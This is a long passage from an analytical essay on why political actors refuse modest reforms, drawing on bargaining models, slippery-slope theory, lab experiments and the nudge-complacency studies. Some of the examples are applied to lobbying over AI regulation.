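In practice, the two sides' forecasts will often differ. With *w* = 5 again, both want the reform if the radical thinks the ally has a 50% chance and the opponent thinks she has a 70% chance. Neither wants it if those estimates are swapped. In that second case, each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does, and the reform never reaches today's veto player, who would have liked it. Political activists tend to be optimistic about their own side, so the second case is probably more common.

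A sunset clause works differently here than it did for the developer. If the reform lapses before the next round of bargaining, the default returns to 2 and the ally is as discontented as before. The radical always accepts such a reform, because it gains 1 today and loses nothing later. But the opponent never offers one, since it would lose 1 today without forestalling the larger reform.

### What the example leaves out

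The radical in the example is certain to make the next proposal, but in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model the election may replace the proposer as well. If the opponent makes the next proposal and the next veto player's ideal is 3, they will move policy to the right. If the reform has moved the default from 2 to 1, they can reach 5 instead of 4, because the new default is worse for that veto player. A modest reform can therefore make a backlash larger, which gives the radical another reason to refuse it.

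When both possibilities are included, the radical's condition keeps the same form, but *p* becomes the probability that the next proposer and the next veto player are on the same side, whichever side that is. Suppose the election is a coin toss. If the winner takes both positions, the reform is certain to leave the radical worse off by 1 later, and the radical refuses it for any weight above 1. If the two sides are certain to split the positions, policy will stay wherever today's decision leaves it, and the radical should accept the reform. Buisseret and Bernhardt expect one side to win both positions more often in parliamentary systems. In the United States the president's party typically does badly in midterm elections, which tends to split control.

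Allies with a veto are of limited use to a radical who probably won't be making the proposals. Buisseret and Bernhardt consider a shift in power from conservative veto players to progressive ones. The radical responds by proposing less reform today only if its own chance of making the next proposal is above a threshold, which would be 65% with the ideals in the example. Below the threshold, the shift matters to the radical mainly because it makes a backlash less likely, and the radical proposes more reform now.

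The shape of the payoffs matters a lot. Buisseret and Bernhardt mostly measure losses by the square of the distance, so an actor minds an extra step much more when policy is already far from its ideal. In the example with *w* = 5 and the radical certain to propose, the radical then gains 144 − 121 = 23 from the reform today. Later, it loses 9 − 4 = 5 if the ally wins and gains 23 if she doesn't. It now refuses only if *p* is above about 99%, compared with 60% before.

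Unlike the radical, the opponent favors the reform more as *p* rises. The reform leaves the opponent worse off by 17 today and by another 17 if the ally loses, but better off by 35 if she wins, so the opponent offers it once *p* is above about 39%. Between 39% and 99%, the opponent offers the reform and the radical welcomes it. If people fear disasters more than they value triumphs, opponents should often offer concessions to forestall larger reforms, and radicals should rarely hold out.

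Buisseret and Bernhardt show that the opponent can still propose more reform than the radical when losses are proportional to distance, so the result doesn't depend on squared losses. But the result only compares the sizes of the two proposals and doesn't require the radical to refuse reform altogether. With squared losses, the radical often prefers to take part of the reform it could get today.

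Another assumption is that the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the ally could write the bill, she would set policy at her own ideal of −3, whether the default was 2 or 1, and the radical would agree. The radical would then lose nothing later by accepting the reform today. Most advocacy groups are closer to the radical's position in this case, because they can influence legislators but can't dictate the text of a bill.

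### When the veto player looks ahead too

The basic model has a far-sighted proposer and a short-sighted veto player, who compares each offer with the default and ignores its effect on the next round. In an appendix, Buisseret and Bernhardt give the veto player the same foresight as the proposer. In their numerical example, current policy is 4, today's veto player has an ideal of 0, and the radical has an ideal of −14. After the election, the radical will make the proposal with probability 0.9. With probability 0.8, an ally with an ideal of −5 will replace the veto player. The later period gets 90% of the weight.

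A short-sighted veto player would accept any policy between −4 and 4, but the radical proposes 2.2 and saves its leverage for later. A farsighted veto player foresees what the radical and the ally would do with a default like 2.2 and would accept anything down to −11.94 to avoid it, so the radical proposes −11.94 at once. Once the default is beyond the ally's ideal, there is no further change that both the ally and the radical would want, so policy can't move any further left.

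So the radical doesn't hold out in this example, because it can use the threat of the next election without waiting for it. The veto player would be better off if she could commit to ignoring the future, but she can't. If the opponent made the offer, it would propose −5, which is also the policy the veto player would like best given what is coming. That is more than the opponent could get a short-sighted veto player to accept, even though the opponent's ideal is +14.

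Foresight can also lead a veto player to refuse an improvement. In the earlier example with present policy at 2, suppose that the opponent will make the next proposal and that the next veto player's ideal is 3 with probability *q* and −3 otherwise. Moving policy from 2 to 1 brings it closer to the ideal of today's veto player, which is 0, but it also means that a right-wing sweep would end at 5 instead of 4. She gains 1 now, loses 1 later with probability *q*, and gains 1 later otherwise, so she refuses whenever *w*(2*q* − 1) > 1. The radical's calculation is the same, so under this condition both reject a reform that would make them better off today because it could let their common opponent move policy further right later.

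Buisseret and Bernhardt find that under such conditions the radical may even propose a policy it likes less than the present one, and the veto player may accept it, to limit how far the opponent can later move policy. They connect this with left-wing governments that privatise state industries. They also quote Gerhard Schröder, the former German chancellor, who defended his market-oriented reforms in 2012 by arguing that if his side did not modernise the country, "others will modernize us". This is weak evidence of motive, because Schröder was writing years later and a social democrat who has passed unpopular market reforms has every reason to describe them as protection against something worse.

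### What the models predict

The simplest prediction is that reformers will hold out more when they expect their side to win power, and that opponents will make larger offers at the same time. Both effects should be strongest shortly before an election, when the present policy has little time left to run, and weak or absent when divided control is the likely result. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that Democrats in the US Congress of 2009–2011 may have been in that last position. They expected to control Congress only briefly and then face gridlock, so it made sense to take what they could get immediately.

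The model also implies that politicians who care more about the future hold back more, so it predicts that major changes will come early in a term. For the US Congress from 1974 to 2013, Buisseret and Bernhardt report that members introduced on average 35% of a two-year session's bills in the first four months and almost 70% in the first year. This pattern fits the prediction, but it would also arise if members simply knew that bills take a long time to pass. The figures also count bills without measuring how ambitious they are.

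For AI policy, a useful test would follow the same actors and roughly the same measure as election odds change, for instance in the run-up to the US midterm elections of November 2026. An advocate who opposes a modest law because the compliance costs are too high, or because the regulator is incompetent, should oppose it regardless of the polls. One who is holding out for a larger reform should become more willing to accept the law as a friendly government becomes less likely. If the advocate's willingness doesn't change with the odds, this model is probably the wrong explanation.

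Concessions by opponents are harder to interpret. Polls that predict defeat for a party hostile to regulation may also show that voters like regulation, so the party might offer a modest law simply because it is popular. A scandal or recession that changed the election odds without changing opinion about AI would give cleaner evidence, but such cases are rare and each provides only a few observations. Expectations are also hard to measure, because the relevant forecast is the one each side believed at the time, and campaigners don't usually publish it.

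All these predictions assume that passing the reform doesn't change the election odds. The radical's decision is very sensitive to that assumption. In the first example, with *w* = 5 and the ally's chance of winning at 70%, the radical refuses the reform. But if passing it raised the ally's chance above 72.5%, perhaps because voters rewarded the people who passed it, the radical should accept.

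## Models where a reform changes who decides next

In the examples so far, a reform changed only the terms on which people bargained. Some reforms also change who does the bargaining. A law can extend the vote, set up a regulator or strengthen one lobby against another, and whoever gains power from it will have more say in the next decision. A party may like such a reform and still refuse it because of what those people will do later.

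### Promises about future power

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) includes the example of an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to bring in democracy, which the elite likes least.

Suppose absolutism is worth 2 per period to the elite, constitutional monarchy 3 and democracy 0. If the elite reforms, it gets one period of constitutional monarchy and then democracy for good. Let *d* be its discount factor, and scale the totals so that getting 2 in every period counts as 2. Reform is then worth 3(1 − *d*) and refusal is worth 2, so the elite refuses whenever

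3(1 − *d*) < 2, or *d* > 1/3.

At a discount factor of 0.9, reform is worth only 0.3. An elite that hardly cared about the future would accept the reform for the one good period it brings.

Suppose the middle class values absolutism at 0, constitutional monarchy at 2 and democracy at 3. If it promised to leave the constitutional monarchy alone and kept that promise, both it and the elite would be better off than under absolutism. But once it had the power to introduce democracy, breaking the promise would gain it 1 in every period. The elite foresees this and refuses the deal, so both sides are left worse off under absolutism. This is a commitment problem, in which a party can't bind itself now on how it will use power it gains later.

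The promise would have to be very reliable to work. If the middle class, once empowered, breaks its word with probability *q* in each period, the elite refuses the reform whenever *q* is above (1 − *d*)/(2*d*), where *d* is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, that threshold is about 5.6%.

The developer in the two-period example kept its veto throughout, and it refused the safety rule because it might not be able to repeal it later. The elite, by contrast, would be glad to have a constitutional monarchy that could not be undone. Entrenchment therefore deters the developer, but it would reassure the elite as long as it also bound the people who gain power.

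An AI bill with a fixed list of duties and one that lets an agency add duties could have identical effects in their first year. A developer might reject the fixed list because it expects that it couldn't get the list repealed, and reject the agency bill because it expects the agency to use that power. An expiry date addresses the first worry, but it addresses the second only if the agency can't do lasting damage before that date or help get itself renewed.

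Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, use the same reasoning to explain why rulers block new technology that would enrich their countries and often the rulers themselves. Innovation can erode a ruler's political advantage over rivals. A ruler who values staying in power at 20 and would gain 1 from an innovation should block it if it raises his chance of being overthrown by more than five percentage points. The people who would benefit could promise to compensate him for losing power, but they would have no reason to pay once he had lost it.

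Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers are most likely to block innovation when they are neither very secure nor facing strong rivals. Very secure rulers have little to fear from change, and rulers with strong rivals may lose power if they fail to modernise. Rulers in between have the most reason to resist, because they are safe only as long as nothing changes. The paper's examples include the rulers of nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary, who were slow to allow railways and industry.

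### When power shifts in small steps

A shift in power doesn't always lead to refusal. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide territory between them. In every period, one state, the challenger, proposes a division, and the other, the defender, accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so a defender that gives up land today will be weaker tomorrow, and the challenger can't make a binding promise not to ask for more.

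Fearon proves that the defender never fights at once, even though it is still strong, if three conditions hold: neither state likes risk for its own sake, land can be divided as finely as the states like, and a small transfer of land never makes a large difference to the odds of winning a war.

Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war costs the defender 2. Each side starts with half the land, and its chance of winning equals its share. Controlling everything forever is worth 10, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the defender. If the defender gives up 2% of the territory, it gets 0.48 now and can still fight next period, when fighting will be worth 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8. Conceding is therefore also worth 0.48 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3, so the defender is just willing to do it.

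In the next period, the challenger demands another 2%. The defender yields again, and keeps yielding until it is so weak that it surrenders the rest without a fight. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he takes from Thomas Schelling. The defender still loses everything, but more slowly, because the effect on future power makes it more stubborn. If land had no military value, the challenger could have demanded 20% in the first period. Instead, it needs ten periods to get that much.

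Giving way can therefore be the best choice at every step of a slippery slope, even when the slope is real and everyone can see it. The defender correctly foresees where the concessions lead, but accepts them because each one is no worse for it than a war would be. A party that fears a slippery slope also has to show that refusing would stop the slide and that stopping it would be worth the harm refusal causes. People who warn about slippery slopes often leave this out.

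Now suppose that land changes hands only in blocks of 5%. Giving up one block leaves the defender with 0.45 now and a fight worth 2.5 next period, for a total of 0.45 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.7. Fighting today is worth 3, so the defender would rather fight. The challenger would rather keep its half than take even odds in a fight that brings losses even to the winner, so it demands nothing. Raising the minimum size of a concession is therefore enough to replace steady appeasement with a border that doesn't move.

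War results if the challenger prefers fighting to living with the present border. Fearon finds that when concessions come in fixed pieces and both states care enough about the future, war happens at moderate imbalances of power, where one side is strong enough to be dissatisfied and the other isn't weak enough to give in. When power is roughly balanced or extremely lopsided, the border stays where it is.

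A sudden jump in power has a similar effect. Some land, such as the Golan Heights or the far bank of a river, gives whoever holds it a large military advantage. A defender may go to war over a small piece of such land, even though both sides would be better off if the challenger took it and stopped there. Like the elite, the defender can't rely on the other side to stop, because the challenger would have a strong incentive to use its new advantage.

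How far a series of concessions goes depends on how much power each one transfers. In the example, 10% more land adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning. If it added only 5 points, the concessions would stop once the challenger held 90% of the land, or 70% if a war did half as much damage to the defender. If it added more than 10 points, each concession would make the next one easier to extract, and one state would end up with everything or nearly everything. Which state that is depends on how much land each has at the start.

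Fearon suggests that parties designing an electoral system could face the same difficulty as states bargaining over land, since there may be only a few workable systems to choose from. In AI regulation, some stakes seem to be adjustable by degrees, such as a reporting threshold, while others seem to be all-or-nothing, such as whether to create a licensing agency. Under his model, we would expect an industry to give way on many small duties but fight hard over the agency, even if the agency's first rules were mild. The comparison is loose, because a company that loses a lobbying battle usually survives to lobby again, whereas the loser of the war in Fearon's model is eliminated.

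### The same voters, a different majority

A reform can also change the next decision without giving anyone new votes or military power. Legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, points out that the two steps of a slippery slope can rest on different principles. It also doesn't matter whether you can draw a sensible line between them, because other people will decide where to draw it.

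His best example is about street cameras. Say 20% of voters oppose police cameras altogether, 20% want cameras only if the police soon erase the recordings and don't use face recognition, and 60% want the recordings kept and face recognition added. Three in ten of those who like cameras in some form nevertheless think they cost too much. Under these assumptions, the votes are:

| Proposal | If there are no cameras yet | If cameras are already up |
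|---|---|---|
| Limited cameras | 56% | – |
| Cameras with archiving and face recognition | 42% | 60% |

In this example, full surveillance would fail as a first proposal. Limited cameras pass, and once the money for them is spent, the objection to their cost disappears. Full surveillance then passes too, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The first vote would have failed without the moderates who don't mind the cost, who make up 14% of voters. They wanted only limited cameras, but they helped bring about the outcome they like least.

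The slope exists because some voters like the middle option least. They would rather have no cameras, but if the city is going to pay for cameras, they want full use of them. Without such voters, moderates can support cameras with little risk of ending up with full surveillance. Suppose 30% want no cameras, 40% want limited ones and 30% want full surveillance, and both outer groups prefer limited cameras to the opposite extreme. The moderates can then vote with the full-surveillance group to install cameras and with the no-camera group to block full surveillance.

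Volokh shows that a need for enforcement can have the same effect. Suppose marijuana is legal, any change in the law needs 55% of the vote, and a strictly enforced ban has 50% support. A loosely enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Some voters who never wanted a ban then decide they prefer strict enforcement to open contempt for the law, so a proposal to enforce the ban strictly also gets 60%. Repeal gets only 50%, so the strict ban stays.

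He describes several other routes from a first step to a second:

- **Legal cost:** If the government bans guns after registering them, the register may give police grounds to search owners' homes, which they couldn't do house by house.
- **Experience:** A small school-choice programme teaches officials how to run a big one, which reassures voters who feared a botched launch.
- **Equality:** A court may decide that a benefit the legislature gave to one group must go to another as well.
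- **Small changes:** Voters ignore a series of steps because each seems too minor to bother with.
- **Political power:** A burdensome gun register discourages people from buying guns, so fewer voters are gun owners when the next law comes up.
- **Momentum:** Winning one vote makes a movement look strong, and legislators become readier to give it the next.

Complicated rules can lead to further changes because they are hard to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of US obscenity law, where the Supreme Court came within one vote of dropping the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was hard to apply.

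The mechanism most people probably have in mind is a change in voters' attitudes. Voters see that a law exists, assume the reasons for it are sound, and become readier to accept another law with the same justification. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban, as saying that a ban on assault weapons was purely symbolic and useful mainly for getting the public used to confiscation. Although the quotation is good evidence of what one supporter hoped for, it only weakly supports the claim that the ban would have had that effect.

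Volokh considers six ways gun registration could lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: registration could make confiscation cheaper to carry out, and it could make confiscation easier to justify in court. Possible mechanisms are easy to list, but most won't apply to a given bill.

### Regulating one group first

Companies and trade groups can also change sides. Levmore (2010), in *Interest Groups and the Problem with Incrementalism*, argues that a group that opposed a regulation but became subject to it has reason to want its competitors regulated too.

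One of his examples is a smoking ban that covers restaurants but not bars. Suppose the campaigners for a ban have 45 units of political strength, restaurants 30 and bars 25. A ban covering both would fail, 45 to 55. If the campaigners propose a ban for restaurants only, bars have no immediate reason to fight it, since it will send them customers who smoke. The ban passes, 45 to 30. The restaurants now want those customers back, so they join the campaigners, and a ban for bars passes, 75 to 25.

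Bar owners who see this coming should oppose the restaurant ban, even though it would bring them business. A bar owner who said so publicly would be an almost perfect example of someone rejecting an agreed improvement, since bars would have no compliance costs that could explain the opposition.

Levmore considers the problem most striking when a regulation is costly to undo for those who have complied. An owner who has built a wheelchair ramp won't recover the money if the law is repealed, so may as well support making rivals build one. He also points out that the next target often isn't sure whether to resist. A small shopkeeper may like a law that raises costs for large commercial buildings but suspect that small shops will be next.

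Something like this happened in Massachusetts. Reason's *Divide and Conquer* reports that after 70 municipalities, including Boston, banned smoking in restaurants and bars, the bar and restaurant owners' alliance stopped opposing a statewide ban. The alliance's president pointed to how many restaurants the local bans already covered. Levmore's argument would suggest that the alliance would then campaign for the statewide ban, but it only became neutral. It may also have stopped opposing the ban because it expected to lose.

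A law that covers only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would create a similar situation. Smaller developers might welcome seeing their largest rivals regulated, but those rivals would then have a reason to lobby for extending the law to smaller developers. Whether they did would depend on how much they minded the competition. A company that sees small developers as customers for its models might prefer to leave them unregulated.

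Levmore considers two remedies. Compensating the group that is regulated first would give it less reason to turn on its rivals, but the prospect of compensation would encourage more lobbying. Alternatively, lawmakers could disclose how far they eventually intend to go and adopt a moratorium on regulating beyond that limit. Levmore admits that the problem is clearer than the solution. A moratorium also faces the commitment problem, because a legislature that can pass one can usually repeal it.

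A first step can also build support by showing voters what reform is like. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, examine whether governments should reform all at once or gradually when nobody knows how well the reforms will work. Suppose a full reform has a 40% chance of leaving the average voter 10 better off, and otherwise has to be reversed, leaving the voter 8 worse off. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so voters reject it. A partial reform leaves the voter 1 worse off while it lasts, but shows whether the full version would work. If it would, voters move on to the full reform. If not, they reverse the partial one and lose another 2. Starting with the partial reform has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 1 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8, so voters agree to it.

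The order of the steps matters too. If the parts of a reform work badly without each other, a half-finished reform won't last, and voters must eventually complete it or reverse it. If the government starts with a popular part, a majority may later accept an unpopular one to avoid losing the first.

This is a good strategy for people who want the whole reform, and a reason for those who want only the popular part to be wary. But partial reform can also destroy support for the next step. Voters may turn against the programme after a bad first experience, and people who benefit from a half-finished reform may fight to stop it going further, as Joel Hellman found in post-communist economies.

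### When the fear is reasonable

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery-slope arguments, points out that someone who makes such an argument claims only that the first step makes the next more likely. Showing that the next step isn't inevitable therefore doesn't refute the argument. The person making it should still be able to name the mechanism, say who will make the next decision, and estimate how much the first step changes the probability of the next.

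A claim that one reform will lead to another can be checked if it names the mechanism. "Safety reports will lead to licensing" could mean that the reports give officials the information a licensing system needs, or that companies which already file them will want their rivals to need a licence. Looking at what the reports contain would help test the first version, and looking at who lobbies for what would help test the second. A claim only that the public will get used to regulation is much harder to test, though it may still be true.

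The person offering reassurance often doesn't make the next decision. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no slippery slope from its concern about minors' access to cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts that the commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The official may have been sincere, but she couldn't bind the commission's later members. The sequence doesn't show that the first measure caused the second, because attitudes to smoking were changing everywhere.

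Most of these arguments are weakest in how they handle probability. People who fear a slippery slope tend to count the risk of accepting a measure but not the risk of refusing it. For example, a moderate might value limited cameras at 1, no cameras at 0 and full surveillance at −4. If refusing limited cameras guaranteed that there would never be any cameras, she should accept them only if the chance of full surveillance after accepting was below 20%. But if full surveillance has a 10% chance of arriving even after she refuses, refusing is worth −0.4, and she should accept limited cameras as long as the chance of full surveillance after accepting is below 28%.

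Opponents of a reform also tend to forget to multiply the probabilities of the later steps. If the outcome they fear requires three more votes to pass, and each has an even chance of passing once the previous one has passed, the chance of that outcome is 12.5%. The fear is more reasonable when one further decision would be enough.

Volokh defends a cruder rule for people without time for this analysis. They should presume against even minor proposals from groups that also want much bigger ones, unless the benefits are clearly large. That seems sensible for a busy voter, but not for a trade association or an advocacy group with policy staff who can do the analysis. If everybody followed the rule, few modest measures would pass. Volokh calls the resulting loss the "slippery slope inefficiency", where a measure that most people like fails because some of them fear the next one.

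He suggests that a firm limit on the next step can make the first step easier to pass. A constitutional right to own a gun could lead some gun owners to accept registration, because they would no longer expect it to end in confiscation. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 2008, in *District of Columbia v. Heller*. But as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* notes, the vote was 5 to 4 and a later court might overrule the decision, so a cautious gun owner could still reasonably refuse. He also proposes compromises in which each side gets some change in policy, so that neither gains momentum by appearing to win.

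An ordinary AI statute can offer weaker protection. If it lets an agency introduce licensing on its own authority, a developer that fears licensing has no vote in the one decision that could impose it. If the statute instead requires another vote in the legislature, the developer keeps its allies there and gets another chance to object. If both versions contain the same reporting duties and a developer accepts only the second, it fairly clearly objects to who decides next.

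## Laboratory and survey experiments

Models of strategic refusal assume that people foresee how accepting a rule would affect the next negotiation. Someone who votes only on today's payoff would accept every agreed improvement. Economists have looked for this foresight in laboratory games where the result of one round becomes the default for the next. Other researchers have run survey experiments on the complacency effect, in which a modest measure reduces public support for a stronger one. The public can react this way without foresight, but an advocate who refuses the modest measure for this reason has to predict the reaction.

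### Voting when today's result is the next default

Battaglini and Palfrey (2006; journal version 2012), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, put 57 Princeton students into committees of three to divide 60 units of money in each round. A computer picked one member's proposal at random, the committee chose between it and the default by majority vote, and the winner became the next round's default. A die roll then determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 3/4 in most sessions and 5/6 in one, so games lasted four or six rounds on average. This chance serves as the discount factor, because a higher chance puts more of a player's earnings in the future.

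In the simplest games, committees chose from only four divisions, one of which gave everyone 20. In one version, the other three divisions gave two members 30 each and the third member nothing. Two members can then always gain by dropping the third, so the equal split should not last, and committees chose it in only 8% of rounds. In the other version, the alternatives gave one member 30 and the others 15 each. Two members then lose if the committee leaves the equal split, and committees chose it in 63% of rounds.

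Across both versions, 96% of votes went to whichever option paid the voter more in that round. A far-sighted player should vote the same way in these two games, so this result doesn't show whether the voters were short-sighted.

The larger games, where committees could divide the money into any whole-number shares, are more informative. Members voted for their immediate interest 92% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4, and 83% of the time when it was 5/6. In the longer games, most of the exceptions were votes to keep a roughly equal split.

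In a committee where each member has about 20, one member might propose that she and a partner take about 30 each, giving the partner an immediate gain of about 10. Committees with the shorter horizon passed 31 of 45 such proposals, while those with the longer horizon passed 14 of 35. Partners refused the immediate gain more often when they had more future earnings to protect.

Subjects had a reason to refuse two-way deals, because once a committee starts forming them, anyone can be the one left out next time. A member averages about 20 over many rounds either way, so refusing makes sense only if she dislikes swings in her income. Battaglini and Palfrey estimate that their subjects did, to about the same degree as people in other experiments. A taste for fairness looks like a weak explanation here, because when the simple game offered a choice between 30 in a two-way deal and 20 in an equal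 split, subjects voted for the 30 in 56 of 65 cases.

All the data for the longer horizon come from one session of 12 students, so one unusually cautious group could have produced the difference.

### Adding a veto

Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, ran a similar game with 96 students at the University of California San Diego, but gave one member of each committee a permanent veto. To pass, a proposal needed that member's vote and one other. Each round was worth 60 tokens, or $2. The chance of another round was 1/2 in half the sessions and 3/4 in the rest.

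The theory for this game predicts that a player will sometimes refuse an immediate gain. Suppose the default gives the veto player 30 tokens, the second member 30 and the third nothing. The veto player offers the third member a few tokens for her vote, at the second member's expense. If she were short-sighted, she would accept a single token. In the equilibrium Nunnari describes, she refuses anything below 7.5 tokens when the chance of another round is 1/2, and anything below 15 when it is 3/4. In the second case she turns down even 10 tokens, a sixth of the pot, because accepting would leave the veto player with 50 and the power to block any attempt to take them back. The other two could then compete only for the remaining 10.

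Actual offers moved in the predicted direction. When veto players' proposals passed, the partner gained an average of 9.0 tokens in the more patient committees and 5.8 in the less patient ones, while the veto players gained 7.7 and 12.8. The veto players' share also rose from round to round, and once it reached two-thirds of the tokens, it almost never fell below that level.

The subjects seem to have looked ahead less when they voted on proposals than when they made them. A far-sighted member without a veto should prefer tokens to go to the other non-veto member rather than the veto player, because tokens that reach the veto player are mostly lost for good. But with their own gain held constant, non-veto members in the patient committees were no more likely to support a proposal that left more to the other non-veto member, and those in the less patient committees were slightly less likely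 to support it.

In one respect, committees protected the default more than Nunnari's main equilibrium predicts. A division that gave every member at least a quarter of the tokens should have collapsed at once, but it survived into the next round 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% of the time in impatient ones. Nunnari counts this against that equilibrium, but he also shows that other equilibria, in which a three-way split can last, exist when the chance of continuing is above 0.68. Only the patient committees met that condition. The members without a veto may have been protecting each other, each expecting to lose her own tokens next if she helped take the other's. Since more than half of these splits survived even in the impatient committees, some of the persistence was probably inertia.

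### What these games leave untested

None of these games contains an agreed improvement, because the pot is always 60 and one member can gain only if another loses. The games therefore don't test whether two people will both refuse something that benefits them both. Players do sometimes seem to give up money now to protect their position later, and more often when the game is likely to continue.

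That second result distinguishes Dziuda and Loeper's model, in which the players' circumstances keep changing and both players hold a veto. Nunnari cites their model only as theory. He lists two earlier experiments with an evolving default, including Battaglini and Palfrey's, and neither gave anyone a veto.

A direct test would be easy to build. One group of students would take the developer's position from the earlier example. Each could accept a rule that pays her 1 today but has a 0.5 probability of costing her 4 tomorrow, when her partner will be able to block repeal. A second group would be offered the same rule with an automatic expiry after one round. Today's payoffs are identical, so if students refused the first rule and accepted the second, only tomorrow's payoffs could explain the difference. If they accepted both, they would be acting like the short-sighted voters whom the model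 leaves out.

Students' behavior may also be a poor guide to how lobbyists behave. A trade association employs people to think about the next bill and has faced the same opponents many times, so it probably looks further ahead than an undergraduate in a 90-minute session. But the students knew the exact payoffs and the exact chance of another round, and had to answer questions about the rules before they could play. Lobbyists don't know their odds that well, which makes their skill at looking ahead less useful, and even experts can be confidently wrong about what comes next.

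### Voting on reforms and on who decides

Other experiments test a rival explanation for refusal, Fernandez and Rodrik's account of uncertainty about who gains. Cason and Mui studied reform with laboratory subjects in *Testing Political Economy Models of Reform in the Laboratory* (2003) and *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games* (2005). In the 2005 game, taking part in the decision costs something, so members of each group are tempted to leave it to others.

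The cost of voting could change the outcome. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 40 voters are sure to gain 1 each from a reform and the other 60 each expect to lose a third. If voting costs 0.4, none of the 60 will vote, because even a decisive vote would save each of them only a third. A sure winner will still vote if her vote is likely enough to matter, and with nobody opposing, one vote can pass the reform. In organised politics, people who know what they stand to gain probably turn up quite often while those who are uncertain stay at home.

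Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2020), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, asked subjects to choose between two decision rules, one resembling government with checks and balances and the other resembling rule by an unchecked executive. Subjects chose to weaken the checks more often when legislative gridlock would otherwise block a reform.

So people can look at least one step ahead and consider the later decision when choosing who will make it, as the models of shifting power require. The result also suggests that a veto player who keeps refusing popular reforms gives voters a reason to take the veto away, a risk those models mostly leave out. An AI company that relies on friendly legislators to stop bills might therefore have a reason to let a modest one through.

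### Does a small policy reduce support for a big one?

The best evidence for the complacency effect comes from climate policy. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall that the economist Richard Thaler had doubted whether anyone held the view that nudges displace stronger policies, since the only reference he had seen for it was a newspaper commentary. Hagmann and Ho read the commentary, were puzzled by the lack of evidence, and designed a study with Loewenstein.

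In most of a series of six experiments published in 2019, Americans recruited online imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a tax of $40 per ton on carbon emissions. Some could also adopt a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. These participants were free to adopt both measures.

| Experiment | Respondents compared | Support for tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for tax with the nudge, or after it |
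|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, tax described mildly | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, tax described as painful | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2 | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support fell all seven times, but three of the drops (both versions of 1B, and experiment 4) were too small to be statistically significant on their own at the 5% level. The pooled effect is 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37.

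In Experiment 2, Hagmann and colleagues tested whether people just dislike adopting two policies at once, in which case any nudge would reduce support for the carbon tax. They gave some respondents a nudge about retirement saving instead, and support for the tax stayed at 44%. A nudge reduced support only when it addressed the same problem as the tax.

The effect also ran in only one direction, since respondents who decided on the tax first supported the green nudge about as much as anyone else. It appeared outside climate policy too. First offering automatic enrolment in a workplace pension reduced support for expanding Social Security, the US public pension, from 59% to 41%.

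Experiment 3B surveyed alumni of Carnegie Mellon's school of public policy, who are more likely than ordinary respondents to shape laws; 54% said they had held a job that influenced policy. Among those with such experience, the nudge significantly reduced support for both the carbon tax and the Social Security expansion. Knowing about policy apparently doesn't prevent this effect, although only 641 of the 4,455 alumni contacted completed the survey, and their decisions, like those of the other respondents, were hypothetical.

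### How to remove the effect

Respondents usually made the serious mistake of rating the nudge at least as effective as the tax. Given that belief, dropping the tax makes sense, because the nudge costs almost nothing. Experiment 4 therefore tested the effect of correcting the belief. Among respondents who considered the nudge first, support for the tax was 72% if they read that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, compared with 60% if they did not. Telling people instead that revenue from the carbon tax could reduce other taxes raised support to 73%. Both figures are about the same as when respondents considered the tax first. Neither piece of information reduced support for the nudge.

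This result weakens the case for opposing a modest measure on the grounds that it will make the public complacent. An advocate with that worry could instead support the measure and keep saying how little it does. If the result generalizes, she would keep the small gain without losing support for the larger one.

In the experiment, respondents heard one correction from a neutral source moments before they answered. Outside the laboratory, anyone offering that correction would probably have to compete with other people's claims. A bill's sponsors want credit for solving the problem, and the companies it covers have an incentive to call it a strong law.

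### From a drop in support to a lost law

An advocate applying the general test for refusal needs to know how much the modest measure lowers the chance of reaching the long-run goal. The drop in support doesn't measure this, even if the effect is real. Suppose the respondents in each row of the table had voted on the carbon tax in a referendum. The tax would have passed with or without the nudge in four rows and failed both times in two. The nudge would have changed the result only in experiment 3A. Whether a drop changes the result depends on how close support is to the threshold, so a 15-point drop can matter less than a smaller one.

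A measure with 70% public support can still die in a legislative committee, and an unpopular one can pass if its backers are organised. Legislators might react more strongly than the public to a recent law, because it gives them an excuse to move on to something else. Or they might react less, if they have already promised donors or voters that they will vote for the stronger bill. The experiments don't test either possibility.

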